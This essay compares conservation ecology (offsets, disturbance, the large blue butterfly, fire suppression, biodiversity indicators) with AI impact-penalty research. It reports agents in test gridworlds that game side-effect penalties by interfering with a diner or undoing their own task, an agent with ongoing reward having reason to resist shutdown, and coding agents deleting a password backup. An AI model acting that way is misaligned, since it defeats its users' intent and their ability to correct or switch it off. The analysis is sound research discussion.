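The evidence on whether offsets achieve no net loss is thin and mostly discouraging. *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies* reviews 32 reports covering more than 300,000 hectares of offsets. About a third of the policies and individual offsets reported no net loss, mainly in wetlands. Most of the studies measured area, which many ecologists consider a poor guide because a new hectare of wetland may support less life than the one it replaced.

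zu Ermgassen and colleagues made one of the most careful tests, in Victoria. They used satellite images to follow woody vegetation from 2008 to 2018 on land that owners had registered as offsets. They compared it with similar land outside the scheme, and then with land whose owners joined only at the end of the period. The second comparison matters because people who volunteer to protect their woods may never have intended to clear them.

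Neither comparison detected any effect on the 2,702 hectares where the scheme was meant to prevent losses. On another 501 hectares, where trees had room to spread, the first comparison suggested that the scheme had added 138 to 180 hectares of woody vegetation. The second suggested a gain of 19 to 97 hectares, but the effect disappeared when the researchers left out one piece of land. Satellites can't show whether an owner removed weeds or improved the ground flora, so the scheme may have had benefits that the study missed. The researchers still thought it unlikely that Victoria had achieved the net gain it promised.

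In neighbouring New South Wales, an earlier study estimated that existing offsets would need 146 years to prevent as much clearing as the developments had caused. In the United States, most of the wetland that developers created as compensation would not have existed otherwise, but it fell short of the area destroyed by an average of 1,600 acres a year.

A large mine in Madagascar has done better. Its offsets are on track to prevent as much deforestation as the mine caused, because forest in the region was disappearing so fast that protection substantially reduced the loss. But nobody could assess what happened to the mine area's many endemic species.

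Maron, von Hase and colleagues point out that other conservation methods often disappoint too, but are rarely judged against a numerical target. Protected areas in Costa Rica, for instance, prevented deforestation on an estimated 10% of their land over 37 years. This is a fair defence of offsets as a conservation method, but offsets need to meet a stricter standard when they are a condition for allowing damage. When an offset achieves nothing, the forest it was meant to replace has already gone, whereas an ineffective new park leaves wildlife no worse off than before.

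### Three baselines for an agent

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines for an impact penalty. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had omitted only its latest action.

The starting-state baseline resembles an ecologist's use of today's state, and the two inaction baselines are counterfactuals. None of the three uses a state from before the agent arrived. The method that infers people's preferences from the present state of a room uses the past only to work out how the room came to be that way.

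Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small grid worlds. In one, called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a diner, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. Agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility preservation with a starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt. Nobody can restore the starting state once the diner has eaten the sushi, so these agents avoided a penalty by preventing the diner from eating it.

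This is interference, in which an agent keeps the world near the baseline by stopping a change it did not cause. An agent with no impact penalty usually left the dish alone, so the penalty caused the interference. Both inaction baselines prevented it, because the diner would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

In their later work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues give a precise test for this fault. The test removes the task reward and leaves only the reward or penalty for side effects. The agent has an incentive to interfere if it can then do better by acting than by following its default behaviour, such as standing still. When they repeated the Sushi experiment with a neural network that estimated future tasks, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with an inaction baseline.

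The Vase test exposes the opposite fault. The belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With an inaction baseline, many of the agents saved the vase, collected the reward and put it back on the belt.

They did so because the vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every step on which the vase differs from the baseline. If it leaves the vase safe for 15 steps, it loses 15 points. Putting the vase back avoids most of that penalty, and the agent keeps the 50 points either way. AI researchers call it "offsetting" when an agent undoes an effect to return to the baseline.

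Krakovna and colleagues tried eight versions of the penalty with the inaction baseline. Five led the agent to put the vase back on the belt, and one gave mixed results. The other two counted only irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent had no penalty to avoid by putting it back.

Stepwise inaction removed both faults in these tests, whichever version of the penalty the researchers used. The penalty for each change applies once, when the agent makes the change. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent has no further penalty to avoid.

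| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the diner's food, with most measures | leaves the vase safe |
| Inaction | leaves the food | puts the vase back, with most measures |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the food | leaves the vase safe |

Stepwise inaction is a little like Pauly's shifting baseline, since each change the agent makes soon becomes part of what it treats as normal. The comparison is an inference, and it is imperfect because the agent has already been penalized for the damage by the time the baseline moves, whereas a new generation of fisheries researchers may never count the earlier loss.

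### What stepwise inaction misses

In its simplest form, stepwise inaction gives an agent no penalty for breaking a vase by dropping it from a tall building. A moment after the drop, the vase is still intact. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the baseline includes the broken vase.

Designers can fix this with inaction rollouts. The agent simulates what would happen if it did nothing from then on, once with the vase falling and once with the vase still in its hand. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the agent loses points as soon as it lets go. Naiff and Goel note that the simulation must run long enough to catch the delayed effect, which may be hard to guarantee outside a small test.

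Rollouts don't help with effects that the agent ought to undo. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose the agent loses 10 points for a broken vase and 1 point for the time it takes to close the door. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent loses the 10 points when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. It would only lose another point by closing the door, so it leaves it open. With the ordinary inaction baseline, it would close the door, because the vase would then stay intact, as it would have if the agent had stayed at home.

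Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), gives a more serious example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A driverless car speeds up on a straight road and then approaches a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. If the car does nothing, it will keep going and hit the pedestrian. The agent already incurred the stepwise penalty when the car sped up, so it gains nothing by braking.

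Stepwise inaction works badly for driving even without a pedestrian. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash at the next bend. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues observe that the ordinary inaction baseline also fails if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

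The coffee example resembles the 40 hectares of forest because in both cases real damage counts as no loss when compared with a bleak counterfactual. The forecast for the driverless car is correct, however, while a developer may have exaggerated the threat to a forest. The car's designer has instead chosen the wrong alternative, since nobody would let the car carry on with no driver. "Follow the road" might be a better default, but Krakovna and colleagues think it would be difficult to define one like this without tailoring it to each task.

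Krakovna prefers to return to the ordinary inaction baseline and change the task reward. In the Vase test, the agent could earn points for every step the vase is safe, instead of 50 points at once. It would then lose reward by putting the vase back, but would still have a reason to close the front door.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore other damage. Many tasks have no clear end state. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that designers still need a baseline that allows useful undoing and prevents harmful undoing. That seems right, because both inaction baselines treat the door and the vase alike. To tell them apart, the agent has to know that the user wanted the vase to survive but needed the door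 open only briefly.

### The baselines in the mown meadow

None of the published tests includes a meadow, so this example is an inference from the definitions. Suppose the impact penalty depends on how much the vegetation differs from the baseline, and the robot arrives in June, when the grass is tall.

| Situation | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer mows each autumn | may block the mower | leaves the farmer alone | leaves the farmer alone |
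| The farmer gives up mowing | may mow against the farmer's wishes | lets scrub grow | lets scrub grow |
| The farmer also hires the robot to mow | keeps the meadow open | may bring the scrub back after earning its reward | has no penalty for neglecting the meadow |

After the farmer mows, the field in October looks very different from the field in June. A robot with a starting-state baseline could reduce its penalty by locking the gate to keep the farmer out, just as the agent in Sushi took away the food. The inaction baselines avoid this because the farmer would have mown if the robot had done nothing.

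If the farmer gives up mowing, interference is less clearly a fault. The diner is entitled to eat the sushi, but some people would want the robot to keep mowing if scrub would otherwise wipe out the last orchids of their kind. The starting-state baseline would encourage the robot to do so for the wrong reason, because it counts any change from the starting state as a loss, and the robot would protect a patch of nettles just as firmly.

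The inaction baselines also reduce the robot's penalty for taking the West route and destroying the orchid. Suppose scrub would shade out the orchid in five years, and the designer uses stepwise inaction with rollouts that give each future year 10% less weight than the one before. The robot would then deprive the meadow of five years of orchids instead of an unlimited number. Its penalty for the orchid would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, of what it would be if the farmer carried on mowing. A developer who claims that a site was already degrading is making the same argument.

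The closest case in the conservation studies is the native grassland around Melbourne. It keeps declining even without new development, partly because invasive plants spread, so it needs active management. Bull and colleagues simulated a scheme there that let developers clear some grassland and manage other parts as offsets. The scheme produced a net gain after about 30 years compared with leaving all the grassland alone, but a net loss compared with the grassland at the start.

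Once the robot has taken over the mowing, "doing nothing" means letting the meadow turn to scrub. An inaction baseline therefore counts the open meadow as a deviation, and a robot that earns its reward at the moment of mowing could then improve its score by planting brambles. Stepwise inaction gives it no reason to plant them, but it also doesn't penalize the robot for failing to mow. The designer could instead define the default as "someone mows every autumn", which is the equivalent of following the road, but would have to know how people look after this particular field and decide that they should continue.

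### Two meanings of offsetting

The word "offsetting" means different things in AI research and conservation. If the robot digs a trench through the grass and then puts the turf back, an AI researcher might call that offsetting. A conservationist would call it on-site restoration, which developers are supposed to try before they consider an offset. For a conservationist, it would be an offset if the farmer instead protected a neighbour's field to make up for the trench.

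Conservation offsets replace one place with another, so someone has to decide whether the two are equivalent. A neighbour's field isn't equivalent to a strip of meadow if an orchid grew only in that strip. An agent that closes a door it opened doesn't need to make this comparison, because it is returning the same door to its earlier state.

A robot with an inaction baseline may have a reason to offset its work by digging up the pipe it has just laid, since the pipe would not be there if the robot had done nothing. A developer who has built a hospital and paid for an offset has no such reason to demolish the hospital. The harm from undoing a change can also grow with time. Naiff and Goel note that people usually welcome an agent closing a door on its way out, but may have made decisions that depend on a change it made long ago. If a village has relied on the pipe for ten years, removing it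 would restore the meadow but cut off the village's water.

An agent could offset losses in one place with gains in another, as in conservation, only if its deviation measure allowed gains to cancel losses. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation do not allow this, whichever baseline the designer chooses.

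## When disturbance preserves and protection destroys

If a robot shielded the meadow from the farmer's mower, scrub would replace it. Mowing, like fires, floods, storms and grazing, is a disturbance, an event that removes living material and opens space.

Disturbances vary in frequency (how often they happen), intensity (how much they kill where they strike) and extent (how large an area they cover). A single total can hide these differences. A farmer who mows a whole field once a year cuts as much grass as one who mows a different tenth of it on each of ten occasions, but the second farmer always leaves some tall grass for insects.

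Ecologists have had little success finding a general rule for how much disturbance is best. They have better evidence that particular species depend on particular disturbances.

### Connell's hypothesis

*Diversity in Tropical Rain Forests and Coral Reefs* (Connell, 1978) proposed the intermediate disturbance hypothesis, that a place holds the most species when disturbances are intermediate.

After a storm flattens a patch of forest, the first species to arrive are the few that happen to be shedding seed nearby. If storms are frequent, the patch never holds more than the few species that can mature quickly. If storms are less frequent, slower-growing species and those that spread less easily have time to establish themselves, and the number of species rises. If storms are very rare, the number falls again because the strongest competitor crowds out the rest. Even if all the species compete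 equally well, the one that best resists disease and bad weather gradually fills the space.

Connell applied the same reasoning to the size of the disturbed area. Only seeds that travel far reach the middle of a huge clearing, and only seedlings that tolerate shade and competition survive in a tiny gap, so a medium-sized opening suits both kinds of species.

Some of the evidence came from the Budongo forest in Uganda. A few species dominated the youngest stands, while older stands had a mix of species. In the oldest, ironwood made up 75% to 90% of the canopy trees and most of the saplings beneath them. Soils were similar throughout, so poor soil could not easily explain the difference. Connell also studied corals at Heron Island in Australia, where hurricanes struck in 1967 and 1972. The storm-damaged slopes had many species. On a slope sheltered by a neighbouring reef, huge old colonies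 of a few staghorn coral species covered most of the surface.

Connell wrote only about organisms that stay in one place, and left open whether the idea applied to birds, insects or fish, or to places outside the tropics. Other ecologists soon used it much more widely.

### Whether the peak exists

In 2013 the ecologist Jeremy Fox argued that researchers should abandon the intermediate disturbance hypothesis, partly because studies had rarely found the peak in diversity that it predicts at intermediate levels of disturbance. Mackey and Currie's 2001 review of studies published between 1985 and 1996 found a peak in 16% of 116 relationships between disturbance and species richness, 19% of 53 that used a diversity index, and 11% of 28 that measured how evenly individuals were distributed among species. The most common result was no significant relationship.

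Fox also rejected three popular explanations of how disturbance helps species coexist. One is that disturbance weakens competition by thinning out competitors. But the same deaths make it harder for the thinned populations to persist. After a fire, for example, a weak species has fewer rivals but also has more losses of its own to recover from.

A disturbance that kills the same share of each species doesn't change their relative numbers, which is a problem for another explanation, that disturbance interrupts competition before the stronger species can win. Suppose two grasses start in equal numbers, and each year one doubles while the other increases by 50%. After ten years the faster grass is about 18 times as common. If each fire kills 90% of both grasses, the faster one is still about 18 times as common after ten years, however many fires there are.

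The remaining explanation is that conditions keep changing, favouring different species at different times. Suppose the first grass doubles in wet years and holds steady in dry ones, while the second grows by 20% in wet years and 50% in dry ones. Over one wet year and one dry year, the first grass multiplies by 2 and the second by only 1.8, so the second falls behind even though it does better in half the years. Changing conditions can keep both species going only if something else helps, such as long-lived seeds that let a species store its gains from good years.

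Sheil and Burslem, in *Defining and defending Connell's intermediate disturbance hypothesis*, replied that none of these explanations was Connell's. Connell's version depends on a trade-off where the species that arrive first are not the ones that eventually win, and Fox had accepted that this can work. They also cited a recent summary in which 46% of results supported the hypothesis. They added that many studies may have missed a peak, because a study can find one only if it includes places on both sides of it. They described the hypothesis as one possible explanation for an observed peak.

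Fox answered that researchers and textbooks don't use the term so narrowly. Connell had even called one of the rejected models an extension of the hypothesis. Mathematical models of the trade-off also differ, with some predicting the most species at intermediate disturbance and others not.

The narrow version seems to survive Fox's criticism, but it is of little use to a manager because it can't show whether a given field has a peak, or where. Its predictions are also easy to confuse. *Intermediate disturbance and its relationship to within- and between-patch dynamics* (Collins and Glenn, 1997) describes a 19-year experiment in which researchers burned patches of American prairie at different frequencies. Plant diversity fell steadily as fires became more frequent, but it was highest at an intermediate time after a fire. A designer who read only the second result might have a robot burn the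 prairie too often.

### A butterfly that died out on nature reserves

The large blue butterfly lays its eggs on wild thyme. After about three weeks the caterpillar drops to the ground, where red ants mistake it for one of their own young and carry it into their nest. It spends the next nine or ten months there, eating the ants' grubs.

Thomas reports in *Why Did the Large Blue Become Extinct in Britain?* that Britain still had at least 30 colonies of the large blue butterfly in the early 1950s but only four by the mid-1960s. Ploughing, tree planting, building and quarrying accounted for about half of all the colonies lost. Others vanished from land that looked unchanged, and the decline was as fast on nature reserves as elsewhere. Thomas and Schönrogge (2019) report in *Conservation of co-evolved interactions* that rare butterflies often died out faster in British protected areas than in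 nearby woods and farmland.

Conservationists set up nine protected areas for the large blue butterfly between 1930 and 1969 (Yong, 2009, *How research saved the Large Blue butterfly*). At one site they put up a fence to keep out butterfly collectors, but it also kept out grazing animals. The turf grew, and the colony soon died.

Thomas began full-time research in 1972. Over six years, a team measured 18 factors at the butterfly's stronghold on Dartmoor, including where females laid their eggs and which ants adopted the caterpillars. Only the factors involving ants affected population size. Caterpillars were five times as likely to reach adulthood in the nests of one species, *Myrmica sabuleti*, as in those of other red ants. That species needs warm soil, and if the turf grows taller than about 1.4 centimetres, it shades the ground and similar ants take over.

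Farmers had stopped grazing many hillsides because it no longer paid, and from the mid-1950s the disease myxomatosis killed many of the rabbits that had also kept the turf short. According to the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology, researchers found that many of the butterfly's former sites still had thyme and red ants, but the red ant species it needed was scarce or missing. An agent that judged such a site by its plants, or by whether red ants were present, would have registered no loss until the butterfly was gone.

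Thomas says that the last colony's site was well grazed but too small, so neglect does not explain the colony's loss, contrary to the impression Yong's account gives. By 1973 the population had reached about 300 adults, more than the ant nests could feed, and overcrowding cut it to about 100. Droughts in 1975 and 1976 left about 16 adults in 1977 and five in 1978. The researchers raised the next generation partly in captivity, but the 22 adults that emerged in 1979 failed to mate. Thomas thought that starting the right measures five years earlier would almost certainly have saved the butterfly.

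The team then restored 52 grasslands by clearing scrub and bringing back grazing animals, and began releasing butterflies from Sweden in 1983. By 2008 there were more than 30 colonies. Thomas, Simcox and Clarke (2009), in *Successful conservation of a threatened Maculinea butterfly*, report that their models correctly predicted how the ants and butterflies would recover across 78 sites, which is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. In 2022 the butterfly flew in record numbers on a record number of British sites, according to The Ecologist's *Return of the large blue*.

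Later data also support the explanation. *Densities of the endangered Large blue butterfly Phengaris arion vary by 100-fold* (2025) covers 19 restored sites, some for 33 generations. The best site held 129 times as many butterflies per square metre as the worst, and the density of the host ant's nests explained the difference better than any other factor the researchers examined. Droughts had much smaller effects.

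### Putting out the mild fires

Firefighters in many countries try to put out every wildfire. Each fire they stop leaves unburned wood and undergrowth that can feed a later fire. Suppression also means that a larger share of the remaining fires are fierce, because crews can stop mild ones much more easily.

Suppose 90 mild fires and 10 severe ones start in a year, and crews put out 81 of the mild fires and one of the severe ones. Nine of each remain. There is one fewer severe fire, but severe fires now make up half of the total instead of a tenth.

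Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, call this the suppression bias. They used a simulation to estimate its size because there are almost no large landscapes where people leave every fire alone. They simulated thousands of fires under identical conditions and varied only the firefighters' response.

| Result | No suppression | Maximum suppression |
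|---|---|---|
| Share of burned area that came from the largest 1% of fires | 4% | 91% |
| Years for burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 | 14 |
| Years for burned area to double as fuel builds up | 94 | 19 |

Maximum suppression more than doubled, on average, the share of each fire that burned at high severity. Average severity rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 3, about as much as 102 years of simulated climate change would add. Concentrating suppression on the fiercer fires and letting more of the mild ones burn reduced the high-severity share by about 17% compared with no suppression.

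Kreider and colleagues assumed in their model that mild fires are easier to stop, so it was bound to show some bias towards severe fires. They used the simulation to estimate how large that bias might be in North American forests under a high-emissions climate scenario. The simulation doesn't test whether suppression causes fuel to accumulate, because the researchers set the amount of fuel themselves.

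*Fire deficit increases wildfire risk for many communities* compares the forest around 160 Canadian communities with the wider region. Around about 55% of the communities, a smaller share of the forest had burned recently than in the region as a whole, and around 15% the share was larger. Recently burned forest is usually less flammable, so fire crews stationed near towns may have made the surrounding forest more dangerous by putting out fires. But towns differ from remote forest in other ways, so the cause is hard to establish.

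A 2024 meta-analysis by Davis and colleagues comes closer to a test. They pooled studies of wildfires in the western United States that had burned through both treated and untreated forest. Where managers had carried out controlled burns, alone or after thinning the trees, later wildfires were 62% to 72% less severe. The benefit fell by more than half after ten years, so managers have to repeat the burns to maintain it.

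In Kreider and colleagues' simulation, suppression still reduced the area burned. In the simulation in *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, strong active firefighting cut the burned area of a Mediterranean landscape by up to about 89%. A firefighting agent that lost a point for each hectare burned this year would therefore put out every fire it could. If its designer penalised average severity instead, the agent might leave some mild fires alone, but it could also lower the average by lighting more mild fires.

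### When steadiness makes a system fragile

Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, saw fire suppression as one example of a general pattern. An agency at first succeeds in reducing the variation in something people want to control, such as fires, floods or insect outbreaks. People build houses beside the forest or on the floodplain because it now seems safe. Meanwhile the agency concentrates on doing the same job more cheaply, and the ecosystem loses its ability to absorb a shock. When control eventually fails, more people are in danger and the ecosystem recovers less well. Holling and Meffe recommended that managers keep the important kinds and ranges of natural variation.

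The redundancy among the meadow's grasses shows how this could happen. Suppose a farmer waters the meadow every summer, so the drought-tolerant grass loses its advantage and the other two crowd it out. Hay yields are steadier for years, until the pump breaks during a drought and no grass survives.

Holling and Meffe drew on cases in which control had gone wrong, so we can't tell from them how often control fails. Water companies have kept germ levels in drinking water very low for decades without causing a comparable collapse. Holling and Meffe accepted that control works for simple, well-defined problems in which causes lead directly to effects.

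Conservationists also saved the large blue by closely controlling the height of the turf rather than letting it vary. The last colony was fragile because its site was small, and the researchers' remedy was to enlarge the breeding area. In both the butterfly and forest cases, someone removed a disturbance without knowing what depended on it. This conclusion is narrower than Holling and Meffe's but better supported.

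### Helpful side effects and agents that do nothing

An impact penalty that counts every change as a loss discourages helpful changes too. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the AI running a chemical plant discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while it works. People would want this, but removing the gas is a change, so the penalty gives the AI a reason not to do it. The penalty would also discourage a pipe-laying robot from clearing brambles away from the orchid, even at no extra cost. Lowering β, the scale of the penalty, would make the robot more likely to clear the brambles, but also more likely to break a vase.

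In some environments such a penalty discourages almost all action. Weather is so sensitive to small disturbances that a robot crossing a field could change which days are rainy a few weeks later. If the agent compares the world where it moved with the world where it stood still, it finds huge differences whatever it does. Lindner and colleagues call the result an inaction incentive. With a high β the agent does nothing, and with a low β it may cause real damage, because the penalty doesn't distinguish that damage from the chaotic effects of moving at all.

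This matters most when ordinary actions such as walking have these effects. A large penalty would cause little trouble if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, had them. The problem also grows as agents become better at prediction, because an agent is penalised only for the weather changes it can foresee. Designers could describe the world more coarsely, but even a coarse description would include whether it rains, and an advanced agent may choose its own description.

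This may be why SafeLife agents penalized for every changed cell usually earned no reward on levels with random growth, though Lindner and colleagues did not run experiments on it.

Lindner and colleagues take a possible solution from Armstrong and Levinstein, which is to compare probabilities instead of single outcomes. Suppose the chance of rain on a given day next month is 30% whether or not the robot crosses the field. If the robot simulates one future for each choice, there is a 42% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) that it rains in only one of them. Across 100 distant towns, the robot would appear to have changed the weather in about 42. Comparing the probabilities instead gives a difference of zero. If the robot opened a dam, the chance of a flood might rise from 1% to 90%, and the penalty would reflect that increase.

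In 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version of this idea. A working version would probably remove the penalty for chaotic effects, but it wouldn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Clearing the brambles raises the orchid's chance of survival, and a measure that counts any change in probability would penalise that increase too.

Inaction rollouts, which simulate one action followed by doing nothing, can also discourage useful disturbances. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent could never jump, because in the simulation it would make no attempt to land. By inference from their example, an agent could also never start a controlled burn, because the simulation would show it lighting the grass and then ignoring the fire. They suggest simulating what the agent would really do next, which here would include putting the fire out.

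An inaction baseline avoids interference, but it gives the robot no reason to mow the meadow, and it would have given a robot no reason to save the large blue. A robot that took over a site in 1955, after the sheep had gone and the rabbits had died, could have let the turf grow and the butterfly die out without penalty.

### Preserving a state, a range or a process

A designer who wants the robot to keep the large blue alive could have it preserve a particular state of the grassland, a range of variation in the grassland's state, or the process that maintains the grassland.

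| What the robot preserves | Possible rule | What it has to know | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state | Keep the turf at 1.4 cm | The right height | The right height changes |
| A range | Keep the turf between 1 and 3 cm | How much variation is harmless | The damage happens within the range |
| A process | Keep sheep on the hill as before | Which process matters, how much of it and when | The process stops having the same effect |

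The best turf height has risen to about 2.1 centimetres as the climate has warmed in recent decades, according to the University of Oxford's *Securing the future of the globally threatened Large Blue butterfly*. On the hottest banks, the ant prefers turf of 10 to 15 centimetres, which is too tall for thyme to flower, so the butterfly lays its eggs on wild marjoram instead. A robot that held every site at 1.4 centimetres would now keep the turf too short.

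A range allows for some change. If L and U are the lower and upper limits and x is the height of the turf, the penalty is

d = max(L − x, x − U, 0)

Under a rule that keeps turf between 1 and 3 centimetres high, the turf on a 1970s hillside could have grown from 1.4 to 2.5 centimetres without penalty, enough to drive out the ant. A robot could also satisfy the rule by holding the turf at exactly 2 centimetres for a century, but this would remove the variation that Holling and Meffe wanted to keep. To prevent this, the designer would have to specify how much the turf should vary over time as well as its limits. Records of past variation can help, but someone has to choose which period to use, as with any historical baseline.

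Preserving a process requires the least knowledge of what depends on it. British farmers kept the large blue butterfly alive by grazing the hills, without knowing that the ant mattered. "Keep grazing these hills as before" would have been good advice in 1955, even though nobody could have said how tall the turf should be. But a robot would need some way to tell which processes to continue. Collectors, for example, had also been visiting those hills for generations, and conservationists thought stopping them would help.

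The details of a process can matter as much as whether it continues. *A Unique Population in a Unique Area*, a study of a related butterfly in Poland's Białowieża Forest, notes that abandonment and more intensive management have both harmed grassland butterflies there. Mowing keeps the grassland open, but mowing too early cuts down the plants on which the caterpillars are still feeding. Climate change can also make an old schedule impractical. *Climate change is narrowing and shifting prescribed fire windows* reports that the periods when crews in the western United States can safely carry out controlled burns are getting shorter and moving to different times of year.

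The people who look after the large blue monitor the ants and butterflies and adjust the grazing to suit, rather than following any one of these rules. A robot could do the same, and would probably outperform a robot with any of the fixed rules in the table. But it could do so only because someone had already decided that the purpose of the grazing was to help the butterfly.

### Disturbance as an excuse

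People who want to cut down a forest can also say that forests need disturbance. Connell warns in his paper against treating all disturbance alike. Elephants in Ugandan forests destroy many young trees, but they prefer the fast-growing species and leave young ironwood alone. They therefore speed up the change to a forest with few species, whereas a storm that felled mature ironwoods could have the opposite effect.

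The right amount also differs from place to place. *Population Traits and Threats of Phengaris arion* describes the large blue in western China, where overgrazing is the most pressing threat. The plant the butterfly depends on there has almost disappeared from heavily grazed land near towns and villages, but is common where grazing is light or fences keep livestock out in summer. Fences therefore seem to protect the species in China, although a fence helped destroy a colony in England. A robot that had learned from the English case that grazing is good and fences are bad would do harm in western China.

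This causes a problem for a designer who exempts useful disturbances from the impact penalty. If the designer exempts flattening grass because grazing flattens it, the pipe-laying robot can destroy two species on the North route without penalty. Sheep usually bite off the leaves and leave the roots, so the grass grows back, but a trench removes the roots too. The exemption would have to specify how much of each plant the robot may remove, how often and over what area.

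Software needs disturbance too. If nobody deletes old log files, a server eventually runs out of space and stops working, so an agent that refused to delete anything would be a poor administrator. But the coding agents that deleted the password backup were also tidying up. Before Thomas's team changed the grazing, they knew which ant the butterfly needed and how short the turf had to be, and they could check within a few years whether the ants had returned. The coding agents had much less evidence that deleting the backup would improve the folder, and they couldn't restore the file if they were wrong.

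## When a measure becomes a target and a boundary replaces it

The team that restored the large blue could visit each hillside and count the ants. A government that has to report on thousands of species relies on indicators instead, and an indicator can become less informative once people are rewarded for improving it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when the authorities use them to control the economy.

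### The Red List Index

In 2011 the ecologist Adrian Newton applied Goodhart's law to the Red List Index, one of the main indicators of global biodiversity. The index summarises the Red List, on which the International Union for Conservation of Nature sorts species by their risk of extinction. Assessors use criteria such as population size, rate of decline and range. Each category has a weight, from 0 for "least concern" through near threatened (1), vulnerable (2), endangered (3) and critically endangered (4) to extinct (5). For N species,

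RLI = 1 − (sum of weights) / 5N

The index is 1 if every species is of least concern and 0 if every species is extinct.

Suppose an agency looks after ten species, five near threatened and five critically endangered. The weights add up to 25, so the index is 0.5. The agency spends its budget on two near threatened species, which recover to least concern, while one of the critically endangered species dies out. The weights now add up to 24, and the index rises to 0.52.

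Newton warned that treating the index as a target could draw effort away from the species that most need help and towards those that move the index most easily. The category thresholds add to this problem. If population size alone decides the category, a species with 50 to 249 mature individuals is endangered and one with 250 to 999 is vulnerable. Raising a population from 240 to 260 therefore improves the index, but raising one from 60 to 240 does not. Assessors move a species to a lower-risk category only after it has stayed out of the higher-risk one for five years, so brief boosts don't count, but agencies could still favour species near a threshold. Newton's argument identifies an incentive but doesn't establish how often agencies act on it.

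### Counting hectares

A protected area is a boundary within which certain activities are forbidden. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity also made the total size of these areas a target, agreeing to protect 17% of the world's land and 10% of its seas by 2020. The target also called for protected areas to be well managed, well connected and representative of different ecosystems. But Barnes, Glew and colleagues (2018) write in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy* that governments concentrated on the percentages. By then, at least 40% of countries had protected 17% of their land. Yet over the previous decade, the world's protected areas had become only slightly more representative, no more than if governments had placed new ones at random.

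Barnes and colleagues see this as an instance of Goodhart's law. Land that nobody wants to farm, log or build on is cheap to protect but in little danger. A government that wants credit for the number of hectares it protects does best by protecting large areas of this land. In the invented example below, each reserve costs $1 million and protection stops all clearing.

| Reserve | Cost per hectare | Hectares protected | Share that would otherwise be cleared | Hectares of clearing avoided |
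|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote mountains | $100 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Lowland forest | $1,000 | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |

The mountains contribute ten times as much to the target, while the lowland reserve prevents four times as much clearing.

An area target can go wrong in other ways. Some reserves are "paper parks", with a legal boundary but hardly any staff or money. New reserves can weaken old ones if the same rangers have to cover more land. Once a country reaches its target percentage, the pressure to do more disappears. Barnes and colleagues compare using area targets to judging a health service by its number of beds, without checking whether it has trained staff or its patients live.

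In 2021 the conservation planner Bob Pressey and colleagues argued more broadly that common measures of conservation don't show how much loss conservation efforts have avoided. In Costa Rica, where protected areas prevented deforestation on an estimated 10% of their land, a count of protected hectares would overstate the forest saved about tenfold.

But avoided loss would also be vulnerable as a target. An agency rewarded for it would have a reason to exaggerate how much forest was about to disappear, just as a developer seeking offset credit does. Barnes and colleagues suggest estimating avoided deforestation by comparing protected forest with similar forest elsewhere. That makes exaggeration harder but requires years of data, whereas anyone can add up hectares. Cheap land may also be worth protecting if a new road is likely to reach it in 20 years. The case against area targets is therefore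 strongest when governments use them alone.

### Several measures at once

Barnes and colleagues want targets that refer to conservation outcomes. They praise another of the 2010 targets, which called for preventing the extinction of known threatened species. Officials track it with the Living Planet Index and the Red List Index. The Red List Index measures something closer to what conservationists want than a count of hectares does, but Newton warned about this index too.

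The Kunming–Montreal framework, which replaced the 2010 targets in 2022, kept an area target and raised it to 30% of land and sea by 2030. It also set up a longer list of indicators. Governments are expected to report the coverage of protected areas, the Red List Index, a similar assessment of ecosystems, the extent of natural ecosystems, and the share of populations within species that are large enough to keep their genetic diversity. Many other indicators are optional.

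Using several indicators makes it harder to hide a failure. If a government protects only empty mountains, its coverage may rise while its Red List Index falls. But having several indicators also makes countries harder to compare. If one country improves its coverage and another improves its Red List Index, the indicators alone don't show which has done better. Combining them into a single score would restore the ranking, but someone would have to choose the weights, and governments would again have one number to aim at. Optional indicators make comparison harder still, because countries can report different ones.

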